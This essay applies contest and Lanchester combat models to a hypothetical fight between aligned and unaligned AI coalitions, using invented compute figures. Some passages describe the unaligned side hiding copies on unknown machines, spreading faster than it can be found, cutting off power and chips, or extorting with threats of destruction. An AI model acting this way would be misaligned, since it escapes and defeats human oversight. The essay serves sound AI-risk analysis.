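# Capability growth during conflict and how the offense-defense balance changes with investment

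## What a stationary contest model holds fixed

In economics, a contest is a struggle in which each party spends resources to improve its chance of winning and cannot recover them whether it wins or loses. Wars, lawsuits, strikes and election campaigns are all contests. The basic equation comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who used it to study rent-seeking (spending effort to win a privilege, such as a monopoly licence). Jack Hirshleifer later applied it to conflict more widely. The standard models are stationary. Each side has a given strength, a formula turns the two strengths into a chance of victory, and neither the strengths nor the formula changes during the fight.

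Holding each side's capabilities fixed is a mild simplification for two armies that fight for an afternoon, but a much larger one for two groups of AI systems that could improve their own software or start more copies of themselves before the fight was over.

Suppose there are two such coalitions. One is aligned with humans, meaning that its systems pursue what the people responsible for them want, and it holds 60 units of compute, the hardware on which AI systems run. The other is not aligned and holds 40. The unit is arbitrary and both amounts are invented, so the results computed from them illustrate how the formulas behave and are not estimates of any real conflict.

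### From strength to a chance of winning

The contest success function is the formula that links strength to victory. *Success functions in large contests* (Azrieli and Chambers, 2024) defines it as the mapping from the contestants' choices to each one's probability of winning. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006) likens it to a production function, except that the two parties' inputs work against each other and the output is wins and losses. The two sides' chances must add up to one, and adding strength must raise a side's own chance and lower its opponent's.

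Most work uses the ratio form. If the two strengths are A and B, the chance that A wins is

A^m / (A^m + B^m).

A's odds of winning are the ratio A/B raised to the power m. With 60 against 40, the ratio is 1.5, so at m = 1 the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the aligned coalition wins with probability 0.60. At m = 2 the odds are 2.25 to 1, a probability of 0.69. At m = 5 they are about 7.6 to 1, a probability of 0.88. The hardware is the same in all three cases, but the smaller coalition's probability of winning falls from 0.40 to about 0.12.

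The exponent m is the decisiveness parameter. Hirshleifer at first called it the "mass effect parameter", and Garfinkel and Skaperdas prefer "effectiveness". It can be understood as a measure of luck. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a derivation in which each side's performance in battle is its strength multiplied by a random factor, and the better performance wins. The ratio form follows if the random factor has a particular distribution, and a higher m corresponds to less randomness. As m goes to infinity, the larger force always wins. The combat equations that Frederick Lanchester published in 1916 give the same result, and Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, treats them as the limiting case of the ratio form.

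Hirshleifer's purpose in that paper was to argue for an alternative, the difference form, in which the outcome depends on the gap between the two strengths:

1 / (1 + e^(k(B − A))).

Here k plays the role that m plays in the ratio form. The gap between the coalitions is 20 units. The aligned coalition's chance of winning is 0.60 with k at 0.02, 0.69 with k at 0.04, and 0.88 with k at 0.1. These match the ratio form's figures to two decimals, so a single pair of strengths cannot show which formula is right. The formulas respond differently when the strengths change, which matters a good deal if both sides keep growing. Multiplying both strengths by the same number does not change the ratio form's answer, while adding the same number to both does not change the difference form's.

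The two forms also give different results for a side that does not fight at all. Under the ratio form, a coalition that commits nothing loses everything, however little its opponent commits. Under the difference form with k at 0.02, it still has a 0.23 chance of winning against 60 units, or keeps 23 percent of the prize. Hirshleifer thought this result more realistic in many cases, since even an unopposed victor has to find and extract the spoils. He also noted that, in military experience, the largest gain comes from going from slightly fewer troops than the enemy to slightly more. The difference form's curve is likewise steepest at equal strength, while the ratio form's is steepest below it. Against 60 units at m = 2, each added unit is worth more than the one before only up to about 35 units.

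Hirshleifer's rule of thumb was that the ratio form suits a uniform battlefield with full information and weapons that stay effective, while the difference form suits conflicts with refuges, poor information and a victor who gets exhausted or distracted. A conflict between two AI coalitions could have features of both. Software does not tire, which favors the ratio form, but a coalition that could hide copies of itself on machines its opponent did not know about would have a refuge, which favors the difference form. The ratio form is the default below because most of the literature uses it and because m has a clear meaning in it.

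Hirshleifer allows 0.60 to be read as either a 60 percent chance of taking the whole prize or a certain 60 percent share of it. The two are equivalent for a party that cares only about its average gain. Garfinkel and Skaperdas use them interchangeably on that assumption, but warn that the actual outcomes can be very different. People who depend on the aligned coalition would presumably care whether it was certain to keep 60 percent of the world's compute or had a 40 percent chance of keeping none.

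These formulas have respectable theoretical support. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya sort the known derivations of contest functions into four types, and the family that includes the ratio form has a derivation of every type. Empirical support was much weaker, at least when Garfinkel and Skaperdas surveyed the field in 2006 and knew of no empirical estimates of these functions. Nobody can look up the value of m for a conflict between AI systems, so it makes sense to check how a conclusion changes across a range of values.

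### The paradox of power

The calculations so far put all 60 units on one side and all 40 on the other into the fight. A coalition that did this would have nothing left for production. When each side can choose how much to commit, the larger side's advantage can disappear.

In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) observed that poorer combatants often improve their position relative to richer opponents during a struggle. He explained that the poorer side has good reason to put a larger share of its resources into fighting.

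Each coalition splits its resources between fighting, F, and production. In the simplest version production is additive: a unit of resources makes a unit of output whoever uses it, and the outputs go into one pot. The pot is then Y = 100 − F₁ − F₂. The contest divides it, so the aligned coalition (side 1) receives p₁Y, where

p₁ = F₁^m / (F₁^m + F₂^m),

and the other coalition receives the rest, p₂Y. Only fighting effort enters the formula for the shares. Both sides choose at the same moment, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither side gains by moving alone.

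Consider what the aligned coalition gives up when it moves one more unit from production to fighting. The pot shrinks by one unit, of which it would have received the fraction p₁, so the move costs it p₁. In return its share of the pot rises. Differentiating the formula for p₁ shows that the share rises by m·p₁·p₂/F₁, so the gain is that amount times Y. At the best choice the cost equals the gain, which gives

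F₁ = m·p₂·Y.

The same reasoning for the other coalition gives F₂ = m·p₁·Y. Divide one equation by the other and F₁/F₂ = p₂/p₁. But the ratio form makes p₂/p₁ equal to (F₂/F₁)^m. Both can hold only if F₁ = F₂. Each side therefore gets half the pot, and substituting ½ for the shares and 100 − 2F for Y gives the common fighting effort:

F = 100m / (2(1 + m)).

At m = 1, each side puts 25 units into fighting. The aligned coalition began with 60 units, so it has 35 left for production. The other side began with 40 and has 15 left. Their combined output, the pot, is 50, and each side ends with 25.

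The larger side's advantage disappears because the equations for F₁ and F₂ contain neither the 60 nor the 40. Resources affect the outcome only through their total, which sets the size of the pot, so both sides have the same incentive to fight and commit the same amount to fighting. The aligned coalition's extra 20 units all go into production, and its opponent wins half of that production. The smaller coalition fights with 62.5 percent of its resources and the larger with about 42 percent.

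The smaller side gains here only in relative terms, going from 40 percent of the resources to 50 percent of the income. In peace, each coalition would have kept what it made, 60 units for the larger and 40 for the smaller. Fighting leaves the smaller side with 15 units less than that and the larger side with 35 less. For the smaller side to gain in absolute terms, the starting split must be more lopsided. With 80 against 20 at m = 1, the poorer side puts in all 20 and ends with about 24.7.

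The equal split lasts only while the poorer side has enough resources for the common effort. Garfinkel and Skaperdas give the general condition that the poorer side's resources must exceed m/(m + 2) times the richer side's. With resources of 40 and 60, m must therefore be below 4, which matches the formula for F, since F reaches 40 at m = 4. At m = 1 the limit is a disparity of three to one, as Caruso also finds in *An Introduction to the Economics of Conflict*.

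Beyond the limit, the poorer side puts everything into fighting and would put in more if it could, so the richer side can outspend it. The last two rows of the table come from solving the aligned coalition's equation with F₂ fixed at 40. The second column repeats the simpler calculation, in which both sides commit all they have.

| m | Aligned coalition's chance if both commit everything | Chosen fighting effort (aligned / other) | Final income (aligned / other) |
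|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 25 / 25 | 25 / 25 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 33.3 / 33.3 | 16.7 / 16.7 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 40 / 40 | 10 / 10 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 41.6 / 40 | 10.1 / 8.3 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 44.0 / 40 | 11.5 / 4.4 |

The advantage returns gradually as m rises above 4. At m = 5 the aligned coalition takes 55 percent of the income, still less than the 60 percent of resources it started with. Caruso, following Hirshleifer, calls this the weak form of the paradox, in which incomes are unequal but less so than the original resources. The strong form is an equal split. With these numbers, the coalition's share of income passes 60 percent only when m reaches about 6.2. This fits the qualification in Hirshleifer's summary that the richer side improves its relative position only when conflict is decisive enough.

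Over the range in the table, the two sides' combined income also shrinks as m rises, from 50 at m = 1 to about 16 at m = 10, because more of the 100 units go into fighting. Both sides' incomes fall equally up to m = 4; past that point the smaller side's income keeps falling while the larger side's recovers slightly. Hirshleifer (1995) argues in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* that such a standoff can last only if the decisiveness parameter is low enough and incomes stay above the minimum each party needs to survive. If a coalition needed 15 units of income to keep running, the standoff in the example would fail above m = 2.3, well before the smaller side ran out of resources to fight.

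The paradox is fairly sensitive to the assumptions about production. Suppose the aligned coalition makes two units of output from each unit of resources while the other makes one. By Garfinkel and Skaperdas's formula for unequal productivity, the aligned coalition's share of the pot at m = 1 falls from 50 to 41 percent, because it now gives up more output by fighting and so fights less. Making the two sides' production more complementary has the opposite effect. *The Paradox of Power* (Heley 2022) restates Hirshleifer's equations with a parameter s that rises with complementarity, where s = 1 is the additive case. Setting s = 2 and m = 1 in the example gives the aligned coalition about 54 percent. The exactly even split is therefore specific to the additive case, but the tendency toward equality persists under a moderate change.

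The derivation also requires both sides to play their best replies. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested this on 279 people in 24 experiments. The subjects' choices were far closer to the Nash equilibrium than to full cooperation, though they drifted somewhat toward cooperation, more so when the same partners met repeatedly. We don't know whether AI coalitions would behave like these subjects.

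The common pot is probably the assumption that fits AI systems least well. Under it, everything either side produces is open to capture. A coalition with well-defended data centers could presumably protect part of its output, and the smaller side would then have less to gain from fighting hard. Whether the coalition could do this depends partly on the offense-defense balance, which is how effective investment in attack is compared with investment in defense. Neither of the basic formulas represents this balance.

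### What stays fixed, and when that is tolerable

Unlike a formula alone, Hirshleifer's model lets the two sides choose. It still holds constant each side's starting resources and the value of m, and it fixes the number of rounds at one.

The model fixes the coalitions' combined resources at 100 units. Whatever they produce is income that arrives after the fight, so none of it adds to their fighting strength. An AI coalition could instead reinvest its output during the fight. It could run more copies of its already trained systems on any suitable hardware it acquires, or improve the software so that each unit of hardware does more. Hirshleifer noted that each side's effort could be multiplied by an effectiveness coefficient, but left the coefficients out for simplicity. Leaving them out would be hard to justify here. If the unaligned coalition doubled the work it got from each unit, its 40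 units would count as 80. With everything committed at m = 2, the aligned coalition's chance of winning would fall from 0.69 to 0.36, even though neither side's hardware had changed. Growth also adds a third use for resources, besides fighting and producing. The derivation of equal fighting efforts assumes only those two uses, so its result may not hold when growth is included.

Keeping m constant means assuming that luck matters as much at the end of the conflict as at the beginning. One reason to doubt this is that identical copies have identical flaws. An attack that works against one copy may work against thousands, so a slight edge in finding such flaws could affect the outcome far more than it would against a varied opponent. But improvement might also make an advantage less decisive, for example if both sides got better at hiding backups, so whether m rises or falls needs a separate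 argument.

The model has only one round. Caruso describes the choices in it as "simultaneous once-and-for-all", so neither coalition can watch what the other does, lose some machines and reconsider. A conflict between AI systems might consist of many small engagements, and the number of engagements matters even if nothing else changes. Suppose the aligned coalition has a 0.60 chance of winning each of eleven independent engagements, and whoever wins most of them wins the conflict. Its overall chance is then 0.75, the same as in a single engagement with an m of about 2.8. A value of m that fits one engagement can therefore be badly wrong for the whole conflict.

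If the winner of each engagement keeps what it captures, resources change and the engagements are no longer independent. A model by de Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues (2025), described in *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation*, has this feature, though it is not about AI. In it, 10,000 simulated players on a grid cooperate with their neighbors, exploit them or fight them. The winner of a fight takes what the loser staked, winnings carry over to the next round, and in the main runs every player loses a tenth of its holdings each round. The ordinary ratio formula determines who wins a fight, and its exponent, m, stays the same throughout each run. A model can therefore let resources and rounds vary while holding m constant, which helps separate the effects of these assumptions.

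The stationary model is still a fair approximation when the fight is short compared with the time either side needs to change much. Suppose the aligned coalition stays at 60 while the other starts at 40 and doubles its strength every six months. The smaller coalition reaches 44 after about 25 days. With everything committed and m = 1, this lowers the aligned coalition's chance of winning from 0.60 to 0.58, so the original figure is close enough for a conflict that lasts a week. After the full six months the chance is 0.43, and the other coalition is more likely to win.

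The tolerable drift depends on m, because the odds are the ratio of strengths raised to that power. At m = 5, the aligned coalition's chance of winning falls from 0.88 to 0.83 over the same 25 days, and to 0.19 over six months. The stationary approximation is safer if hardware is scarce and software improves slowly, or if the first clash decides the conflict before either side can adapt. It is least safe in a long conflict at high m, where a few weeks of unequal growth can cancel much of the initial lead.

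## When both sides keep growing during the fight

In the last example, only the smaller coalition grew. If both coalitions grow at the same rate, the ratio of their capabilities stays the same but the gap between them widens. Their chances of winning therefore stay the same under the standard contest success function based on the ratio, but change under the one based on the gap.

### Equal growth

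Suppose the aligned coalition grows from 60 units to 600 while its opponent grows from 40 to 400. In the ratio form with m = 1, the coalition's chance of winning stays at 0.60 because the ratio between the two sides is still 1.5. In the difference form with k = 0.02, its chance rises from 0.60 to 1 / (1 + e^(−4)), or 0.98, because the gap grows from 20 units to 200.

Each result follows from an assumption about which changes in effort should leave each side's chances of winning unchanged. Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, derived both forms from axioms, general properties that one might want such a function to have. One axiom is that a contest between any two parties depends only on their own efforts. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, set out the property that separates the two forms. The chances stay the same in the ratio form when all efforts are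 multiplied by the same factor (scale invariance), and in the difference form when the same amount is added to all efforts (translation invariance).

Translation invariance is a strong assumption for large forces. It gives the larger side a 0.60 chance of winning whether it has 1,000 units against 980 or 20 against none. The ratio form at m = 1 gives it a 0.505 chance in the first case and certainty in the second. Jia and colleagues also point out that putting the logarithms of the strengths into the difference form produces the ratio form. The ratio form is therefore right if each doubling of compute adds a fixed amount of fighting ability, and the difference form is right if each extra machine does.

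Hirshleifer recommended the difference form for conflicts with refuges, but growth makes that advice harder to apply. With k fixed, a coalition that commits nothing has a 0.23 chance against 60 units but only about six chances in a million against 600. If its hiding places are still as good as they were, k must have fallen. If k falls in proportion as the forces grow, equal growth has no effect, just as in the ratio form. A fixed k seems to fit best when surplus units can act on their own, for example when each defender occupies one attacker and the spare attackers go after undefended machines. The ratio form fits better when a larger force also has proportionally more to guard. Intermediate cases are also possible, and *New contest success functions* (2014) describes the whole family of functions that satisfy a mixture of the two axioms.

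Equal growth can also matter in a version of the ratio form that allows a draw. Jia and colleagues describe a formula with a constant s in the denominator, which at m = 1 makes the chance that A wins

A / (s + A + B).

One can think of s as the fixed effort of a third contestant, Nature, which wins when the fight ends in a draw. If s is 100, coalitions with 60 and 40 units win with probabilities 0.30 and 0.20, and half of all fights end in a draw. If the coalitions grow to 600 and 400 units, the probabilities rise to 0.55 and 0.36, and only 9 percent of fights end in a draw. The odds between the two coalitions are still 1.5 to 1, but the fight is now much more likely to have a winner.

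### Unequal growth and the length of the fight

When the growth rates differ, the ratio form is easiest to follow in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of winning. If A grows at the continuous rate g₁ and B at g₂, A's log-odds after time t are

m·ln(A₀/B₀) + m·(g₁ − g₂)·t.

The first term is the starting advantage. The second is a steady drift equal to m times the difference in growth rates.

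Suppose the unaligned coalition starts with 30 units and doubles every 4 months, while the aligned one starts with 70 and doubles every 6. (These numbers, like the others in the worked examples, are invented.) The ratio of unaligned to aligned units doubles each year, so the unaligned coalition catches up after 12·log₂(7/3) months, or about 14.7, when each side has about 381 units. That time does not depend on m, because m multiplies both the initial disadvantage and the drift.

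Whether the smaller coalition benefits depends on when the fight is decided. Suppose a single clash decides it, neither side loses anything before then, and the clash has the same chance of coming in each month the fight continues. The length of the fight then follows an exponential distribution. The smaller side's overall chance of winning is the average of its chances at each possible date, weighted by how likely the clash is to come then.

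| Average length of the fight | Smaller side's chance, m = 1 | m = 3 | Larger force always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| 6 months | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 12 months | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| 24 months | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| 48 months | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

In the last column, the smaller side wins only if the fight outlasts the 14.7 months it needs to catch up. High decisiveness hurts the smaller side badly when the fight is short. It makes little difference when fights last two years on average, and helps slightly when they average four.

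Growth therefore matters in proportion to the length of the fight, which gives the larger side a reason to end it quickly. The drift offsets about 7 percent of the smaller side's initial disadvantage in one month and about 164 percent in 24 months. A side with half the advantage in growth rate needs a fight twice as long to get the same benefit. Even when fights last 24 months on average, 46 percent of them end before the two sides are level.

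The difference form is less intuitive because the smaller coalition's chance of winning falls before it rises, even though that coalition is growing faster. The aligned coalition doubles more slowly but from a larger base, so at first it adds more units per month, about 8 against 5, and its lead widens from 40 units to 56 over the first seven and a half months. With k at 0.02, the smaller coalition's chance falls from 0.31 to 0.24 over that period, whereas in the ratio form at m = 1 it rises from 0.30 to 0.40. Someone watching only the gap in machines during those months would misjudge where the conflict was heading. Both forms give 0.50 at 14.7 months. After that, the chance rises much faster in the difference form, and by month 24 the formerly smaller side is practically certain to win, while its chance in the ratio form is 0.63.

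### Growth under fire

So far neither side has lost anything before the deciding clash. Lanchester's combat equations describe the opposite case, a continuous battle in which each unit destroys enemy units at a fixed rate q:

dA/dt = −qB and dB/dt = −qA.

As *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* (2026) shows, the quantity A² − B² stays constant throughout such a battle. The larger force therefore wins, and it has √(A₀² − B₀²) units left. With 60 against 40, the survivors number 44.7. *Lanchestrian Models of Human Combat* also gives the time to elimination, which for equally effective units is

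t = ln((A₀ + B₀)/(A₀ − B₀)) / (2q).

If each unit destroys 0.1 enemy units a month, the smaller side lasts 8.0 months.

Under Lanchester's square law, a force's strength is the effectiveness of each unit times the square of the number of units. To match an opponent three times as numerous, a side needs units nine times as effective. The kind of growth therefore matters as well as the rate. A coalition quadruples its fighting strength by doubling its number of copies, but only doubles it by making each copy twice as effective.

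That advantage of numbers depends on concentrating fire. When each side fires at an area without aiming, or when units fight one against one, Lanchester's linear law applies, and doubling either number or effectiveness doubles fighting strength. It is uncertain which law would describe a fight between AI systems, because thousands of copies can attack the same server but may all try the same few methods.

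When a side grows during a fight, some of its units arrive late. In *Lanchester combat models*, MacKay (2005) concludes that a side whose strength is in numbers should bring all its units into action as quickly as possible. Otherwise it can lose to a smaller force. If 60 units enter the battle in three batches of 20, and the opposing 40 defeat each batch before the next arrives, the 40 win with 20 units left.

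Now let both forces grow at the same exponential rate g while they fight:

dA/dt = gA − qB and dB/dt = gB − qA.

Adding the equations shows that the sum of the forces, S = A + B, changes at the rate (g − q)S. Subtracting them shows that the difference, D = A − B, changes at the rate (g + q)D. So

S = S₀·e^((g − q)t) and D = D₀·e^((g + q)t).

The difference never changes sign, so the side that starts ahead stays ahead. The smaller side is gone when D equals S, because all the remaining units then belong to the larger side. Setting the two expressions equal cancels g and gives e^(2qt) = S₀/D₀. Solving for t gives the same formula as before, so a fight of 60 units against 40 again lasts 8.0 months. Growth changes only the number of survivors. If both sides double every six months, the winner ends with about 113 units instead of 44.7.

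Under the linear law for unaimed fire, equal growth still doesn't change who wins, but it speeds up the fight because losses rise with the product of the two forces' sizes.

Attrition is a more serious obstacle when the smaller side relies on faster growth. In the earlier example, 30 units doubling every 4 months faced 70 doubling every 6. If the forces also fight under the square law, the smaller side's share rises at the start only if its growth advantage outweighs its heavier losses, and in these equations a share that starts to fall keeps falling. The smaller side wins if q is below about 0.030 a month and loses if q is higher. At q = 0.02 it catches up after about 23 months, instead of the 14.7 it would take without fighting. At q = 0.1 its opponent eliminates it in 5.4 months. It would have lasted 4.6 months if neither side had grown, so its faster growth delays its defeat by less than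 a month.

The condition is easier to meet if reinforcements come from factories outside the fight at a constant rate. The aligned coalition's 60 units destroy 6 enemy units a month at q = 0.1, while the other side's 40 destroy 4. With equal production, the gap of 20 would therefore widen by 2 a month. To close it, the smaller side must out-produce the larger by more than q times the initial gap, which here is 2 units a month. If it produces exactly 2 more a month, the gap stays at 20. If it produces 3 more, the two forces are level after 11 months, and if it produces 4 more, after about 7.

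A smaller side that has this surplus from the first day will also survive to use it. The gap shrinks from the start, while the total of the two forces always exceeds the initial gap, so the smaller force cannot reach zero. If production starts late, the smaller side may not survive long enough to benefit. After four months without reinforcements on either side, the larger force has 48.4 units and the smaller has 18.6, and the required surplus has risen from 2 units a month to 3. After eight months without reinforcements, the required surplus is about 4.5 and the smaller side has a fraction of one unit left, so a production advantage that arrives in the ninth month is too late.

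Neither kind of growth continues forever, since chips and electric power run out. *War Duration* describes a model by Bellany in which each side has a ceiling on its force and replaces a fixed fraction of the shortfall in each period. If that fraction is high enough on both sides, neither can eliminate the other. For example, with ceilings of 60 and 40, a kill rate of 0.1 and a replacement rate of 0.2 a month, the forces settle at about 53 and 13. The smaller side loses about 5 units a month and replaces them. If the replacement rate were below 0.15, it could not replace its losses fast enough, and the larger side would wipe it out. The larger force is certain to win under the plain square law, but in this model it may only contain its opponent.

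*Mathematical Modelling of Decision Cycles in a Competitive Environment with Neutral Parties* (McLennan-Smith, Kalloniatis and colleagues, 2022) adds timing to a model in which each population regrows toward a ceiling and losses depend on the product of the two sides' sizes. When one side is nearly beaten, its last members multiply at rate r and the winner destroys them at rate β. If neither side is ahead in its cycle of observing and acting, the victory is stable only if β exceeds r. If the winner has the most useful lead in that cycle, β needs to exceed only two thirds of r, but if it is equally far behind, β must exceed twice r. This may be the more relevant test for software, because a coalition that has destroyed 99 percent of its opponent's copies has not won if the remaining 1 percent can spread faster than it can find them.

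### Whether a rival's growth can be copied

The examples assumed that one side grows faster. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) gives a reason to expect otherwise. He assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains about as much. The influence has to be flexible, meaning the humans can decide later how to use it. For example, if an unaligned AI makes money by some method, an aligned AI can use the same method and put the money into a different account.

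Suppose that unaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and 99 groups of humans control 1 percent each. If every group can do whatever the AI does, then by symmetry each should end up with as much influence as the AI, so humans together should keep 99 percent. Christiano credits this argument to Jessica Taylor. Applied to two coalitions in a long conflict, it implies that both grow by the same proportion. Under the ratio form, their chances of winning would then stay the same however long the fight lasted.

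Christiano notes that a majority can copy a minority by acting as several groups of the minority's size, but a minority cannot always copy a majority. The argument is therefore reassuring for an aligned coalition with 60 units out of 100, but much less so for one with 30. It is also about long-run influence, so it doesn't rule out a coalition losing a fight before its share of resources has time to matter.

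Christiano considers the assumption a good enough approximation to use as a default, though not strictly true, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. He thinks the most important is alignment. If people can build capable AI systems but cannot make them pursue human aims, building one is a useful strategy only for someone who shares the system's aims. He also considers a group with 1 percent of the resources that might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half. The holders of the other 99 percent cannot use that strategy because they want the world to survive.

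In a July 2025 talk called "Can goodness compete?", Joe Carlsmith set the alignment problem aside and asked whether good values would be at a disadvantage even without it. Several of the disadvantages he listed would make a coalition with good values grow more slowly throughout a conflict. It may refuse to lie, cheat or steal, or reject the fastest way to expand because it involves suffering or tyranny. It may also stop to reflect when a rival does not, or spend resources on keeping its values from drifting as its systems change.

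Other items work more like a handicap in fighting than like slow growth. A coalition that has to protect biological humans can be hurt in ways its rival cannot. People may also be easier to persuade of some values than of others, which a rival could exploit at any time. In the ratio form, a fixed handicap shifts the odds once, while a lower growth rate shifts them further every month.

Christiano's spending example shows that a one-time advantage is not always easy to distinguish from a difference in growth rates. If an AI with 1 percent of the resources spends everything on future influence, while humans spend only a tenth of theirs, the AI might end up with around 10 percent of the influence. Christiano calls this a one-time advantage, which seems right if each side spends a fixed stock once. But if humans reinvest a tenth of their income every year, they also grow more slowly, and the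 AI's share rises past 10 percent.

Carlsmith's hardest case involves agents he compares to locusts, which want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent sooner, which nobody who wanted to use the galaxy for something would do. Other rivals might agree to stop a wasteful race because they all lose by it, but locusts would refuse because they value the race itself.

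How much a 1 percent edge matters depends on how long the conflict lasts. Suppose both coalitions double about every six months, but the one with 40 units grows 1 percent faster than the one with 60. It would take about 29 years to catch up, or about three years if it grew 10 percent faster. The small asymmetries on Carlsmith's list would hardly affect a conflict of a few months, but they could decide the very long competition he has in mind.

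A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought it about 80 percent likely that combat in space would favor the defender in most respects, and so expected only about 20 percent of the value at stake to be lost to locusts. If defenders can hold what they have, a faster-growing rival takes mostly unclaimed resources. Carlsmith was surprised at how confident people are that defenders would have the advantage.

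Equal growth may not be enough to keep a coalition secure, because some investments lose their value as the opponent improves. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models an attacker and a defender whose capabilities develop together. Permanently removing a dangerous capability from a system, such as the power to make irreversible payments, protects against every later attacker. Structural barriers that only reduce the danger must be rebuilt as fast as the attacker's capability grows, and detection methods must be improved each time the attacker becomes more capable. The model's parameters are illustrative, so it cannot show how large these differences are in practice. But it suggests that two coalitions could grow their compute equally and still see their relative security change because they put that compute into different defenses.

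### Growth in actual wars

Data from past wars give little support to the mechanical link between numbers and victory in Lanchester's equations. Lanchester argued that modern weapons let an army concentrate its fire, so the advantage of numbers should be greater in recent battles. The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat, compared force ratios with loss ratios and found that the relationship did not change significantly from the battles of 1600–1900 to those of 1904–1991. In a separate comparison of two collections of battles, it found that force ratios did not predict the winner well.

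Numbers may still matter. Outnumbered commanders often avoid battle unless they have some other advantage, which would hide the effect of numbers in the records. But the findings do make it hard to believe that the larger force always wins. A fairly low m seems more realistic for individual battles, and a lower m gives the smaller side a better chance in a short fight.

The equations also leave out much of what armies do. *Lanchestrian Models of Human Combat* reports Joshua Epstein's objections that Lanchester's armies never withdraw and cannot trade territory for time. Both omissions matter for a side that expects to grow, because retreating lowers the kill rate, and in the example with 30 units against 70, the kill rate decided whether faster growth could change the outcome. Epstein also objected that the equations don't limit how many attackers can crowd around one target.

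There is better evidence on the shape of growth in wartime. *War Duration* describes a study by Voevodsky (1971) of five American wars: the Civil War, both World Wars, Korea and Vietnam. He found that a nation's strength in battle closely followed the curve

S(t) = S∞·(1 − e^(−t/τ)),

where S∞ is the strength it finally approaches and τ is a time constant. The final strength was at least ten times the initial strength. Growth from 60 units to 600 during a conflict is therefore not an extravagant assumption by historical standards. But this curve is steepest at the beginning and then flattens, unlike exponential growth, which keeps compounding.

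A long fight favors the faster grower if growth compounds, but the side with the higher ceiling if growth levels off. Suppose two coalitions start from almost nothing and their growth levels off. The aligned coalition approaches 70 units with a time constant of 12 months, and the other approaches 30 units with a time constant of 4 months. The second coalition leads for the first 3.3 months and trails from then on. Growth that depends on building power plants and chip factories could well level off. Growth from better software might compound for longer, at least until it needed more hardware.

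Voevodsky's curve has limits as evidence. All five wars involved the United States, which could expand its forces far from the fighting. A curve with two adjustable constants can also fit many processes that start quickly and then slow down. Bellany tried to derive the curve from his model of replacement, but *War Duration* points out that his derivation works only if the two sides have equal replacement rates and equal killing rates. Even then, it yields the curve only for the two forces combined, whereas Voevodsky found it for each side separately.

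Bellany used Voevodsky's data to argue that both sides in the major wars of the twentieth century could replace their losses fast enough to avoid elimination, and that stalemate is therefore the normal state of modern war. He attributed the shortness of the 1982 Falklands War partly to distance, which made it hard for either side to resupply. He thought sides break a stalemate by attacking whatever lets the enemy replace its losses, and he saw the growing use of air and missile power against supply lines and industry as a sign of this. *War Duration* questions whether the equations alone lead to that conclusion, but they do show that lowering an opponent's replacement rate can turn a stable standoff into a defeat. In the example with ceilings of 60 and 40, the larger coalition could win without destroying units any faster, by cutting its opponent's replacement rate from 0.2 to below 0.15.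 For AI systems, that could mean attacking power supplies and data centers, or cutting off the supply of new chips.

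## When improvement changes how decisive an advantage is

The growth examples changed the two sides' strengths but kept the decisiveness parameter m constant. Improvement could also change how much luck matters, and m would then vary with time. The log-odds of the side with strength A would be

m(t)·ln(A/B).

If both coalitions grow at the same rate, ln(A/B) stays the same and only a change in m can change the odds. At 60 units against 40, raising m from 1 to 4 increases the leader's chance of winning from 0.60 to 0.84, and lowering it from 1 to 0.5 reduces that chance to 0.55. These figures are the same if the forces have grown to 600 and 400. If the two sides are equal, m makes no difference.

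A rise in m can temporarily lower a smaller side's chance of winning even while that side is catching up. Suppose again that one side has 30 units and doubles them every 4 months, while the other has 70 and doubles them every 6. If m rises steadily from 1 to 4 over 24 months, the smaller side's chance falls from 0.30 to 0.28 in the first three months and returns to 0.30 only in the seventh. The smaller side catches up at 14.7 months, and from then on the higher m increases its chance. By month 24 its chance is 0.90, compared with 0.63 if m had stayed at 1.

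The paradox of power also weakens once m passes 4. Hirshleifer found that a standoff lasts only while m is low enough, so a rise in m could end a long standoff even if neither side had gained on the other.

### More engagements, less luck

Luck tends to average out over many engagements. In the earlier example, the stronger side has a 0.60 chance of winning each of 11 engagements, which gives an effective m of 2.8. With 101 engagements, it wins the series about 98 percent of the time, and the effective m is 9.6. For slight leads, the effective m grows roughly with the square root of the number of engagements, so quadrupling the number about doubles it. If faster systems fit 101 engagements into a month that used to hold 11, the conflict becomes far more decisive even though the odds in each engagement stay the same.

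The calculation assumes the engagements are independent, which is a strong assumption for software. If every copy has the same weaknesses, whatever decides the first engagement may decide most of the others too. Suppose there is an even chance that one shared weakness settles all 101 engagements the same way, and that the stronger side has a 0.60 chance of benefiting if it does. The stronger side's overall chance of winning is then 0.79 instead of 0.98, and the effective m is only 3.3.

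How the results add up also matters. *Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) describes contests in which each side makes several independent attempts and only its best one counts. Suppose two coalitions are looking for a way to take over all of each other's machines, and one makes 60 attempts while the other makes 40, all equally promising. Each of the 100 attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the larger side has the best one with probability 0.60. With 6,000 attempts against 4,000, the probability is still 0.60. If both sides work faster, this kind of conflict ends sooner, but m stays at 1. If the first side to make six discoveries won instead, and each new discovery had a 0.60 chance of being the larger side's, that side would win 75 percent of the time, as in a best-of-11 series.

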